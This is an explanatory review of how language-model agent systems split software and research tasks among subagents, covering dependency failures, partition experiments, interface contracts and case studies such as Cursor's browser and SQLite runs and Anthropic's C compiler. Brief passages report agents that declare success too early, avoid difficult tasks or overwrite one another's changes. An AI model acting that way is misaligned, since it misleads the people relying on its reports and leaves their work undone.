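Systems built on language models can divide every job from scratch because they have no existing departments to reorganize. Typically, a lead agent or a fixed program splits the task and starts a subagent for each part. Each subagent has its own context, the text the model can take into account at once. This contains its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its own actions, but usually not what the other subagents are doing. When the subagents finish, the lead agent or a program merges their results.

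Separate contexts keep irrelevant material away from each subagent. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the advantage researchers cite most often, although nobody had explained well when it outweighs the drawbacks. Separation also hides relevant material from subagents if their tasks depend on each other.

### Two subagents and one file

Suppose a lead agent has to add a sales report to a small shop's software. It asks subagent 1 to write a module that saves each order's price and date to a file, and subagent 2 to write a module that reads the file and adds up each month's sales. Neither set of instructions specifies the format of the file:

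| | Subagent 1, saving orders | Subagent 2, adding up sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A price of $12.50** | 1250, in cents | 12.50, in dollars |
| **3 April 2026** | 03/04/2026, day first | 04/03/2026, month first |
| **Own test** | Save an order and read it back | Add up a sample file it wrote itself |
| **Result** | Pass | Pass |

Git, the tool most programmers use to merge changes, checks only whether two people changed the same part of a file. The subagents edited different files, so Git reports no conflict. After the merge, the report shows the $12.50 order from 3 April as $1,250 of sales in March. The program runs without an error, though an order on 25 April would cause one because there is no 25th month.

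Both formats were reasonable choices, but the second module had a hidden dependency on how the first one stored data. A sentence specifying the format in both sets of instructions would have served as a design rule, and a test that saved an order with one module and calculated its total with the other would have caught the mismatch. A single agent would probably have used one format throughout, because its earlier code would have been in its context.

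The assumption that two modules share can also be a rule about behaviour. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one worker speeds up a price service by saving copies of prices after looking them up, and changes the existing update function to delete a product's saved copy when its price changes. Another worker adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, the service still returns 100 for a product whose price has dropped to 80, because the new function doesn't delete the saved copy.

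### Predictions from research on organizations

The models and cases in the earlier sections suggest four predictions about systems of language-model agents. These are inferences, because that research was about people and simulated firms.

1. Tests of one module will miss damage to others. A subagent that runs only its own tests could improve its part at the expense of the whole, like Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams.
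2. Splits that are too fine will cause repeated rework or lock-in. If each subagent repairs whatever fails in its own part, the repairs may keep undoing one another. If the system accepts only changes that improve the whole, as in Marengo and Dosi's model, it may get stuck where only a joint change to two modules would help.
3. Components that depend on many others will fail most often. A program's main file, which uses all the other modules, resembles the sensitive decisions in Rivkin and Siggelkow's dependent pattern.
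4. A change of architecture will turn a good split into a bad one, because new dependencies will cross the old boundaries.

### Changing the dependencies

Xia and colleagues tested the first prediction by varying the dependencies. They added four functions to Django, a web framework, and asked an agent to write code that called them. Meanwhile, a script changed between zero and four of these functions by renaming them, requiring an extra input or changing the type of their output. The agent could not see the changes. The researchers counted only tests that passed with each piece of work alone but failed with both together.

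When the script renamed functions or added required inputs to them, the number of failures equalled the number of changed functions in every run. Agents that saw the new versions before starting had no failures. A message of about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) describing the changes reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04 across all three kinds of change.

The researchers then made similar changes to 12 existing Django functions. GPT-5.5's code failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs, and a message describing the change fixed 89 of the 108. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about testing, that each agent's work looks correct on its own branch and the breakage appears only after merging.

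These results show the mechanism but not how often it occurs, because the script deliberately broke functions that the agent had to use. Xia and colleagues also had agents repeat 417 pairs of changes that human programmers had made to Django. Combining the two changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. An earlier count was much higher, partly because the researchers ran more tests on the merged code than on each change alone. But the original programmers may have made the changes compatible during review, before the project recorded them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) cites another study of pairs of agents on Django tasks, which found interference in most cases. Estimates of how common the problem is therefore depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose.

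### Changing the partition

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, kept the tasks and the model the same and compared ways to divide the work. GPT-5-mini had to write 28 Python projects from their specifications. Every version of the system received the same outline, which listed the functions in each file and the other files it used:

| Division of work | Small projects: tests passed | Cost per project | Larger projects: tests passed | Cost per project |
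|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 56.8% | $0.25 | 20.1% | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | $0.36 | 23.3% | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 54.1% | $0.23 | 16.3% | $0.38 |
| Files grouped by dependency | 68.1% | $0.18 | 34.1% | $0.67 |

Giving each file its own agent cost 44 to 60% more than using a single agent and barely improved the results. Yang and colleagues attribute this to agents writing conflicting interfaces and having to regenerate code, which fits the prediction about rework. Grouping files by dependency gave the best results and took about half as long as using a single agent. Across 16 of the larger projects, its advantage over a single agent tended to increase with the number of dependencies per file (correlation 0.65).

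In the grouped version, agents also started a file only after the files it depended on were finished, while the agents with one file each all started at once. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of how the files were divided from the effect of the order in which the work was done.

A boundary in the wrong place seems to do more harm than a missing one. Yuan and colleagues looked for points where a single dependency connects two otherwise separate parts of a task, and compared them with where multi-agent systems had divided the work. Performance relative to token use was more closely related to the share of a system's boundaries that fell at these points than to the share of these points it had found. At a false boundary, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. This agrees with Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice to err towards integration.

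Adding agents beyond the number of natural parts also hurt performance. On a set of everyday tasks with an average of 2.8 natural dividing points, Yuan and colleagues' system scored 71.8 with up to four agents. With up to six, it scored 64.0 and used nearly twice as many tokens. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes a likely reason. In some teams of eight coding agents, only four had a part of the specification. The other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask their teammates for everything. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the work, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

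There is less evidence about lock-in. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, give an exact condition for avoiding it. Let Δ be the gap between the current solution and the best one, and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the largest improvements that each agent could make by changing only its own part. For some fixed number μ above zero, every solution that the team reaches must satisfy

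D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ ≥ μΔ

If the condition fails, the team can get stuck at an inferior local optimum, as in Marengo and Dosi's model. This can happen when two modules share an interface that can change only if both agents edit their code at once. In experiments with agents planning robot routes, the sum was at least 0.43 times the gap in every measurement Ilin and Richtárik recorded, so these teams never got stuck this way. It is still unknown how often coding agents do.

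The prediction about components that depend on many others also lacks a direct test. Yang and colleagues' system put such files into one group and handled them late in the process, but the overall results don't show how much this helped.

### One agent or several at equal cost

A team that uses more computing power than a single agent may do better for that reason alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps in total. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a lead agent, some discussed the task as equals, some did both, and in some the agents worked independently until a program joined their answers. The last two columns give the change relative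 to one agent:

| Task | Success of one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (equals) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (lead agent) |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (lead agent) | +57% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (both) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (both) | −70% (independent) |
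| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (equals) | −11% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues explain the extremes by how well the tasks divide. In financial analysis, agents can separately research topics such as regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting job was necessary.

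But the tasks differ in more than their dependencies. The single agent succeeded much more often at crafting than at financial analysis, which left teams less room to improve on it. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They calculate this threshold from two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true value could be well above or below 45%. The office and command-line tasks do not fit the rule well either. The teams also took 58 to 515% more turns than the single agents, depending on their design, so the experiment equalized the limit on computing but not how much each used.

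Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams that used the same number of thinking tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. Their explanation starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem that passing information through another step cannot add to it. An agent that reads another agent's summary can learn no more about the original text than the summary contains. A single agent therefore has the advantage if it has the same thinking budget and uses its context perfectly. Teams should become competitive if the single agent uses a long context badly or the team gets more computing power.

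Yuan and colleagues did not fix the number of tokens but reported it. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, they compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and their own, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a natural boundary:

| Task | One agent | Three existing methods | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole program | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
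| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The existing methods used more tokens than the single agent on all four sets of tasks, so a lack of computing power cannot explain why they did worse on the first two. Yuan and colleagues' method beat the single agent on everyday tasks while using slightly fewer tokens in total. They found that the two kinds of coding work were more tightly coupled than the other tasks, but they judged this from the completed runs, after the scores were known.

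Several agents can sometimes do better than one even on coupled work. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents given well-chosen groups of files beat a single agent by the widest margins on some heavily connected programs. Their model was much weaker, so it may have gained more from shorter contexts, and their agents had an outline of the dependencies from the start.

### What messages repair

Agents that know about a cut dependency could discuss it, as human engineers do. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested whether they do this well. Each of 652 tasks asks for two new features in the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Either one agent wrote both features, or two copies of the same model wrote one each in separate workspaces. A task counted as a success if the merged code passed the tests for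 both features:

| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but this made no significant difference to their success. For most of the models, messages did reduce conflicting edits. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do.

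In one task, two agents had to add options to a function that groups items in a list. One option determined whether capital letters mattered, and it should have been off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. One agent reported that its version had the option on by default, the other did not object, and the task failed.

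In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, success would have fallen somewhat anyway. But if features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

The same division of work can succeed when agents have accurate information about how their plans affect each other. In Ilin and Richtárik's experiments, three agents running GPT-OSS-120B each controlled three robots and had to avoid collisions with the other agents' robots. They rarely succeeded without information about how their routes affected those robots. When a program checked the whole plan and reported these collisions to them, they succeeded in every run and found better plans than one agent controlling all the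 robots.

This program worked from the complete plan, and the script that generated Xia and colleagues' messages had an exact record of what it had changed. The agents in CooperBench had to work out what a partner needed to know. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in recognizing the dependency rather than in sending a message about it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. With six human annotators, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. They also improved results by redesigning systems without changing the model, so weak models were not the only problem.

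This kind of classification cannot show how many failures the partition causes. The sales report could fit all three categories, because the lead agent did not specify the format, the subagents did not ask each other about it, and nobody tested the merged program. These faults did harm only because the partition gave the two modules to different subagents.

Other classifications focus on what passes between agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reviews one that divides failed handoffs into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels because the causes often interact. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same problems occur in successful runs.

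Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange the necessary information. These figures describe what went wrong after the work was split, so they do not show whether a different split would have prevented the failures.

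Experiments that change one thing at a time are better at separating the causes:

| Possible cause | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Zero to four changed functions (Xia and colleagues) | One failure per renamed function |
| Partition | One file per agent, or files grouped by dependency (Yang and colleagues) | 23% or 34% of tests passed on larger projects, though the sequence changed too |
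| Communication | Messages allowed or forbidden (Khatua and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Missing instructions | A description of the other worker's changes (Xia and colleagues) | 89 of 108 runs rescued |
| Lost context | Access to other subagents' results on or off (Yuan and colleagues) | Score of 71.8 or 66.2 on everyday tasks |

Only Xia et al. controlled the number of dependencies between two pieces of work. Kim et al. and Yuan et al. compared different tasks, while Cemri et al. observed failures without varying the dependencies.

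### How agents differ from human teams

Two copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they will often make the same guess. Both subagents in the sales example might have chosen cents, in which case the hidden dependency would have done no harm. But a third copy asked to check their work may share their mistakes. Copies can also disagree, as the pair with the grouping function did, because their instructions and contexts differ and their output is partly random.

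An agent can write a thousand-word message in seconds, but the message takes up space in the recipient's context and may distract it from its own work. Agents, like people, should therefore receive messages mainly from those whose work affects theirs.

Subagents also have no informal contact. Pratt & Whitney's turbine team could approach a fan team about a dependency that nobody had listed, but a subagent has only the channels its designers provide. Open-source programmers can also read and test one another's current code, but subagents in separate workspaces can't do this until their work is merged. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes the problem worse, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check, and a partner in another workspace can offer only such claims.

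Agents may have an advantage over people when an architecture changes. Kasper's engineers had years of habits to unlearn, but new subagents have none, so a lead agent can easily change how the work is divided. It still has to notice that the dependencies have changed. Yuan and colleagues compared a version of their system that set out all the dependencies before work began with one that could add more during the work. On everyday tasks with up to four agents, the flexible version scored 71.8 and the fixed one 68.9. They conclude that the fixed version deteriorates rapidly as agents are added, but both versions lost about eight points between four agents and six. The flexible version's advantage stayed at about three points, and it was smaller on research reports.

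### Do stronger models narrow the gap?

Later results on CooperBench suggest that newer models partly close the gap between two agents and one. *Relic* (2026) analyses runs with GPT-5.5, in which a single agent succeeded on 55.5% of the tasks and two equal partners on 50.5%, a gap of five percentage points compared with 20 for GPT-5. But the partners could also use Git to share their work, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement. Teams with a lead agent did better than either, at 61.8%. Excluding 183 tasks that failed a validity check raised the scores to 66.3% for single agents, 59.1% for equal partners and 74.4% for teams with a lead, without changing their order.

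A better model does not help much if the necessary information is missing. GPT-5.5 failed in 97% of Xia and colleagues' runs when it could not see the changes to Django's functions. It might avoid some of these failures by asking questions or writing more cautious code, but it cannot know that another worker has renamed a function.

Stronger models also do better alone, which leaves less for a team to add. *TeamBench* (2026) compares 13 models working alone and in teams with separate roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from the team and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in both settings, gained only 2.2. Gemma 4 31B, which was also among the stronger models alone, lost 5.6. Part of this pattern could be chance. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a model that was unlucky alone will seem to benefit more from a team.

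## How agent systems choose and repair a split

In CooperBench and in Xia and colleagues' experiments, the researchers decided which agent would do what. A working system has to decide for itself how to divide the work, often before any of the code exists, and then deal with the dependencies it missed.

### Planning the tasks

Many systems start by giving the whole goal to a planning agent, which returns a task graph listing the tasks and the dependencies between them. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes such a system for writing software. Its manager checks which files import others and which files each test uses, builds the graph and assigns tasks to worker agents. A task becomes available only after the manager has merged everything the task depends on. Files that depend on one another in a circle go to the same worker.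 In early trials, agents that split the work as they liked left out important parts.

Geng and Neubig compared teams with single agents running the same model. The tasks were to write Python libraries, with four workers, and to reproduce the code behind research papers, with two:

| Task and model | Score of one agent | Score of team | Team's cost relative to one agent | Team's time relative to one agent |
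|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Libraries, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Libraries, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| Papers, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Papers, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

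The teams always scored higher, but they cost more and took longer, even though the workers ran in parallel. Giving a single agent 200 steps instead of 100 barely helped and sometimes made the result worse, so extra steps alone probably don't explain the gain. The task graph may not explain all of it, because the workers also had shorter contexts and separate copies of the code.

A dependency graph goes out of date if nobody revises it. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor, a coding software company, had an agent plan a dependency graph for building a web browser. Agents working from it in parallel got more done, but the results were not much better, because the agents had no way to communicate or give feedback on the project. In Cursor's later design, a planner can hand large pieces to other planners, and every worker sends back a note with its findings, concerns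 and departures from the plan. The planner can then change later tasks.

### Reading dependencies from the code

If the code already exists, a program can list which files use which others. For new projects, Yang and colleagues ask a language model to outline each file's functions and imports. Another call to a model grades the outline and sends it back for revision if the average grade is below 7 out of 10. The system then looks for a partition P with a low value of

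T(P) = W(P) + αC(P)

W(P) is the time the longest chain of work takes when each agent does one task at a time. C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies between agents, and α converts it into time.

Suppose each task in the six-task example takes ten minutes and each cut dependency adds five. Ignoring any rework that the loops cause, the times are:

| Division | Longest chain | Cut dependencies | Total |
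|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 minutes | 0 | 60 minutes |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 40 minutes | 2 | 50 minutes |
| {A, B, E}, {C, D, F} | 40 minutes | 6 | 70 minutes |

Only the first pair of agents is faster than a single agent. If each cut dependency added more than ten minutes, the single agent would be faster than both pairs.

Yang and colleagues' system uses a few rules to divide the files instead of calculating T for every partition. A file that more than 40% of the others use gets its own agent, so that other work doesn't delay it. Files that use more than 40% of the others go to one integration agent, and a clustering algorithm groups the rest. If almost every file depends on almost every other, the system puts them all in one group and works through them in sequence.

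If the outline omits a dependency, every later step will omit it too. Even a good partition won't be enough if the task is too hard for the model. This was probably the case for the web framework Flask, which had the most dependencies per file of all the projects and failed all 482 tests however it was divided.

### Dividing by question, file or feature

Research often divides naturally by question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that turns a user's query into separate questions and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent receives an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Because the subagents search and read rather than edit shared files, they can't break one another's results, though they may duplicate work or leave gaps.

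Vague instructions led subagents to misinterpret the task or repeat each other's work. When the lead agent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both studied 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system also started 50 subagents for simple queries. The lead agent has to wait for each group of subagents to finish, so it can't redirect one that has misunderstood its question.

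Designers can divide code by file or by feature. Giving each file to one agent prevents overlapping edits, but a feature may need changes in several files. Giving each feature to one agent lets that agent test it from end to end, but two features may need changes in the same file, as they usually did in CooperBench.

### Interface contracts

An interface contract is a design rule for agents. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the program that runs the agents enforce such contracts. Each worker declares the functions its module will offer, with their inputs and the form of their outputs. The program creates placeholders from this declaration, so other workers can write code that uses the functions before they exist. It rejects a finished module that clearly differs from its contract. If a contract changes, workers whose code relies on the changed part cannot finish until they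 read the new version.

On average, this system raised the share of tests passed by 28.2% and cut the time taken by 16.5% compared with teams that exchanged ordinary messages. Both kinds of team had three workers and the same model, plan and allocation of modules, so the gain can't come from a better partition or a stronger model. The contracts may not account for all of it, because the program also showed workers one another's findings about a piece of code when they opened it.

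The program checks contracts without running the code, so it can miss a mismatch in meaning. In the earlier sales report example, both modules could correctly declare price as a number while one used cents and the other dollars.

An interface can also be missing from the plan. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed. Of these, 69 required the core to give two of the libraries access to its record of running functions, a connection that no agent on the team was responsible for.

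### File ownership and separate copies

With Git, each agent can have a worktree, its own working copy of the project on a separate branch. This protects unfinished work from other agents' edits. When Geng and Neubig replaced worktrees with a looser separation between workers, the scores of teams using Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 59.1 to 56.1 on libraries and from 63.3 to 55.5 on papers. A single agent scored 57.2 on papers, higher than the teams without worktrees.

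*Claim Plane* (2026) points out that giving agents separate copies of the code doesn't make their changes compatible. It proposes that agents declare their planned changes so that a program can detect incompatible plans before anyone writes code. This works only to the extent that agents can foresee what they will need to change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends testing each branch separately and then testing the merged code. It also warns that worktrees are not completely isolated. For example, permanently allowing a command in one worktree usually allows it in all of them.

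### Messages and integrating agents

An agent that discovers a missed dependency can tell the others, but they have to recognize that the message matters to their work. On average, Xue and colleagues' system beat teams with ordinary messages by 28.2% and single agents by 10.6%, so those teams did worse than the single agents.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes an early Cursor system in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, and they often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. After Cursor separated planners from workers, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a browser in about a week.

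An integrating agent combines finished pieces into one version and resolves conflicts between them. Cursor tried sending every change through such an agent but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin thought at the time that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Lin's later report, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, says workers are bad at this and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor therefore introduced a neutral agent that acts only when two changes conflict.

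An integrating agent can also introduce its own faults. In one of Lyu and colleagues' projects, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, the main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every import line contains such a string, so the compiler could no longer handle imports. The agent then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs and so missed the fault.

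### How a test divided the compiler project

A good test of the whole can show where a split has failed and can sometimes make a task divisible. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C without a lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file named after it, and Git prevented a second agent from claiming the same task.

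At first the work was easy to divide because the test suite contained many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was what Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

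Carlini made the task divisible by using GCC, an established compiler that already worked:

1. A test program compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled its share correctly.
3. If the kernel fails, the test program recompiles some of the new compiler's files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.

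If one file out of 1,000 causes the failure, repeatedly halving the set of possible files finds it in about ten attempts. Agents could now work on different bugs in different files. The kernel's files depended on one another as much as before, but each agent could see whether its own fix worked, just as Simon's burglar could hear a click when a dial was set correctly. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked separately, and finding them required another search method.

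The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but its output runs less efficiently than GCC's does even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed with it. The project's structure was probably not the only reason it succeeded, since an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

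Carlini and Cursor drew different lessons about how strict tests should be. Late in the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes. Cursor found that requiring every change to be free of errors slowed the whole system, because many agents tried to fix the same small mistake. So Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate, and it recommends a final clean-up before release.

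### Redrawing the split

Cursor later asked its old and new systems to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The new system could change its division of work in several ways:

- **Duplicate designs.** Planners in the old system sometimes built the same thing twice. In the new one, no two parts of the plan may settle the same question, and agents record decisions in shared documents.
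- **Oversized files.** When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.
- **Changes to core code.** An agent may change core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, which leads other agents to the comment.

With the model Grok 4.5, the two systems compared as follows:

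| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Less than 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Software packages | 54 | 9 |

Cursor stopped the old system early because its conflicts were accelerating. Its code had 54 packages, including three for SQL, the language of database queries, which Cursor presents as a sign that planners had duplicated one another's work. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new system later passed every test with every combination. Each comparison used the same models and time limit, so the improvement came from the system. But Cursor changed many things at once, including the version control software, so the results don't show which change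 mattered most.

### Gains from more tokens or better models

Anthropic's research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. The improvement can't come from a stronger model, but it might come from more computing power. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. On a public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

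Lyu and colleagues compared the same coding product with and without subagents on tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program. Scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed:

| Model | 30 random tasks: one agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents | 16 hard tasks: gain from subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times | 8.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times | 6.0 points |
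| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times | 2.8 points |

On the random tasks, a single agent did at least as well at equal cost. Much of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on those tasks came from one program, which added 2.5 points to the average.

On the hard tasks, part of the benefit of subagents came from extra checking. GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 6.7 points without subagents when a short instruction told it to try out the original program before writing its own. This raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of the average gain. The instruction hardly helped GPT-6 Sol and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's average.

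Better structure can also matter in very long runs. On a program that displays differences between files, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file. A team divided its code among 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues also told a single agent to split the work into modules and test each one, which closed at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. But on the Solidity compiler, the single agent finished ahead of the team.

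Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a better division of work helps. Their agents, which worked on files grouped by dependency, passed more tests and cost less than a single agent using the same model.

### The case for one agent and the case for many

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against splitting work among agents. In Yan's example, two subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first may misunderstand its task and imitate Super Mario Bros. Even if both have the complete instructions, they may choose different visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing. Every action involves small decisions that nobody writes down, and decisions made separately can conflict. Yan therefore recommended a single agent with the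 full history of the work, and a model that summarizes this history when it gets too long.

This argument is strongest for tasks where many small choices have to fit together and no test can check whether they do. Anthropic likewise considers multi-agent systems poorly suited to work where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

The argument for large teams is that some work is too big for one agent. When Lin first asked a single agent to build a browser, it lost track of what it was doing and repeatedly declared success too early. Another large project translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a model did most of this work, writing more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

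In April 2026, Yan partly revised his position in *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026). He still recommends that only one agent at a time write code, but says that others can usefully advise that agent and review its code. A reviewer that starts without the writer's context finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide larger projects among several copies of Devin. Yan remains sceptical of loosely organized swarms and argues that the browser and compiler projects had a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks.

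Cursor's SQLite experiment partly answers this objection, because the agents never saw the test suite that Cursor used to grade them. But they had a very detailed manual for a widely used program, whose code the models had probably seen in training. A team designing a new product would have neither advantage. Anthropic, Cursor and Cognition also sell coding agents and were reporting on their own systems. None of them gave a single agent the same budget as the group of agents for the compiler or the browser.

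A single agent is the safer choice when the work fits in its context and the parts have to agree on many unwritten details. A team is more useful when the work is too large for one context and someone can specify and check the parts separately. As models improve, a single agent may become the better choice for some tasks that now suit a team. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, tested its work for longer than GPT-5.6 Sol and divided its code into more files.
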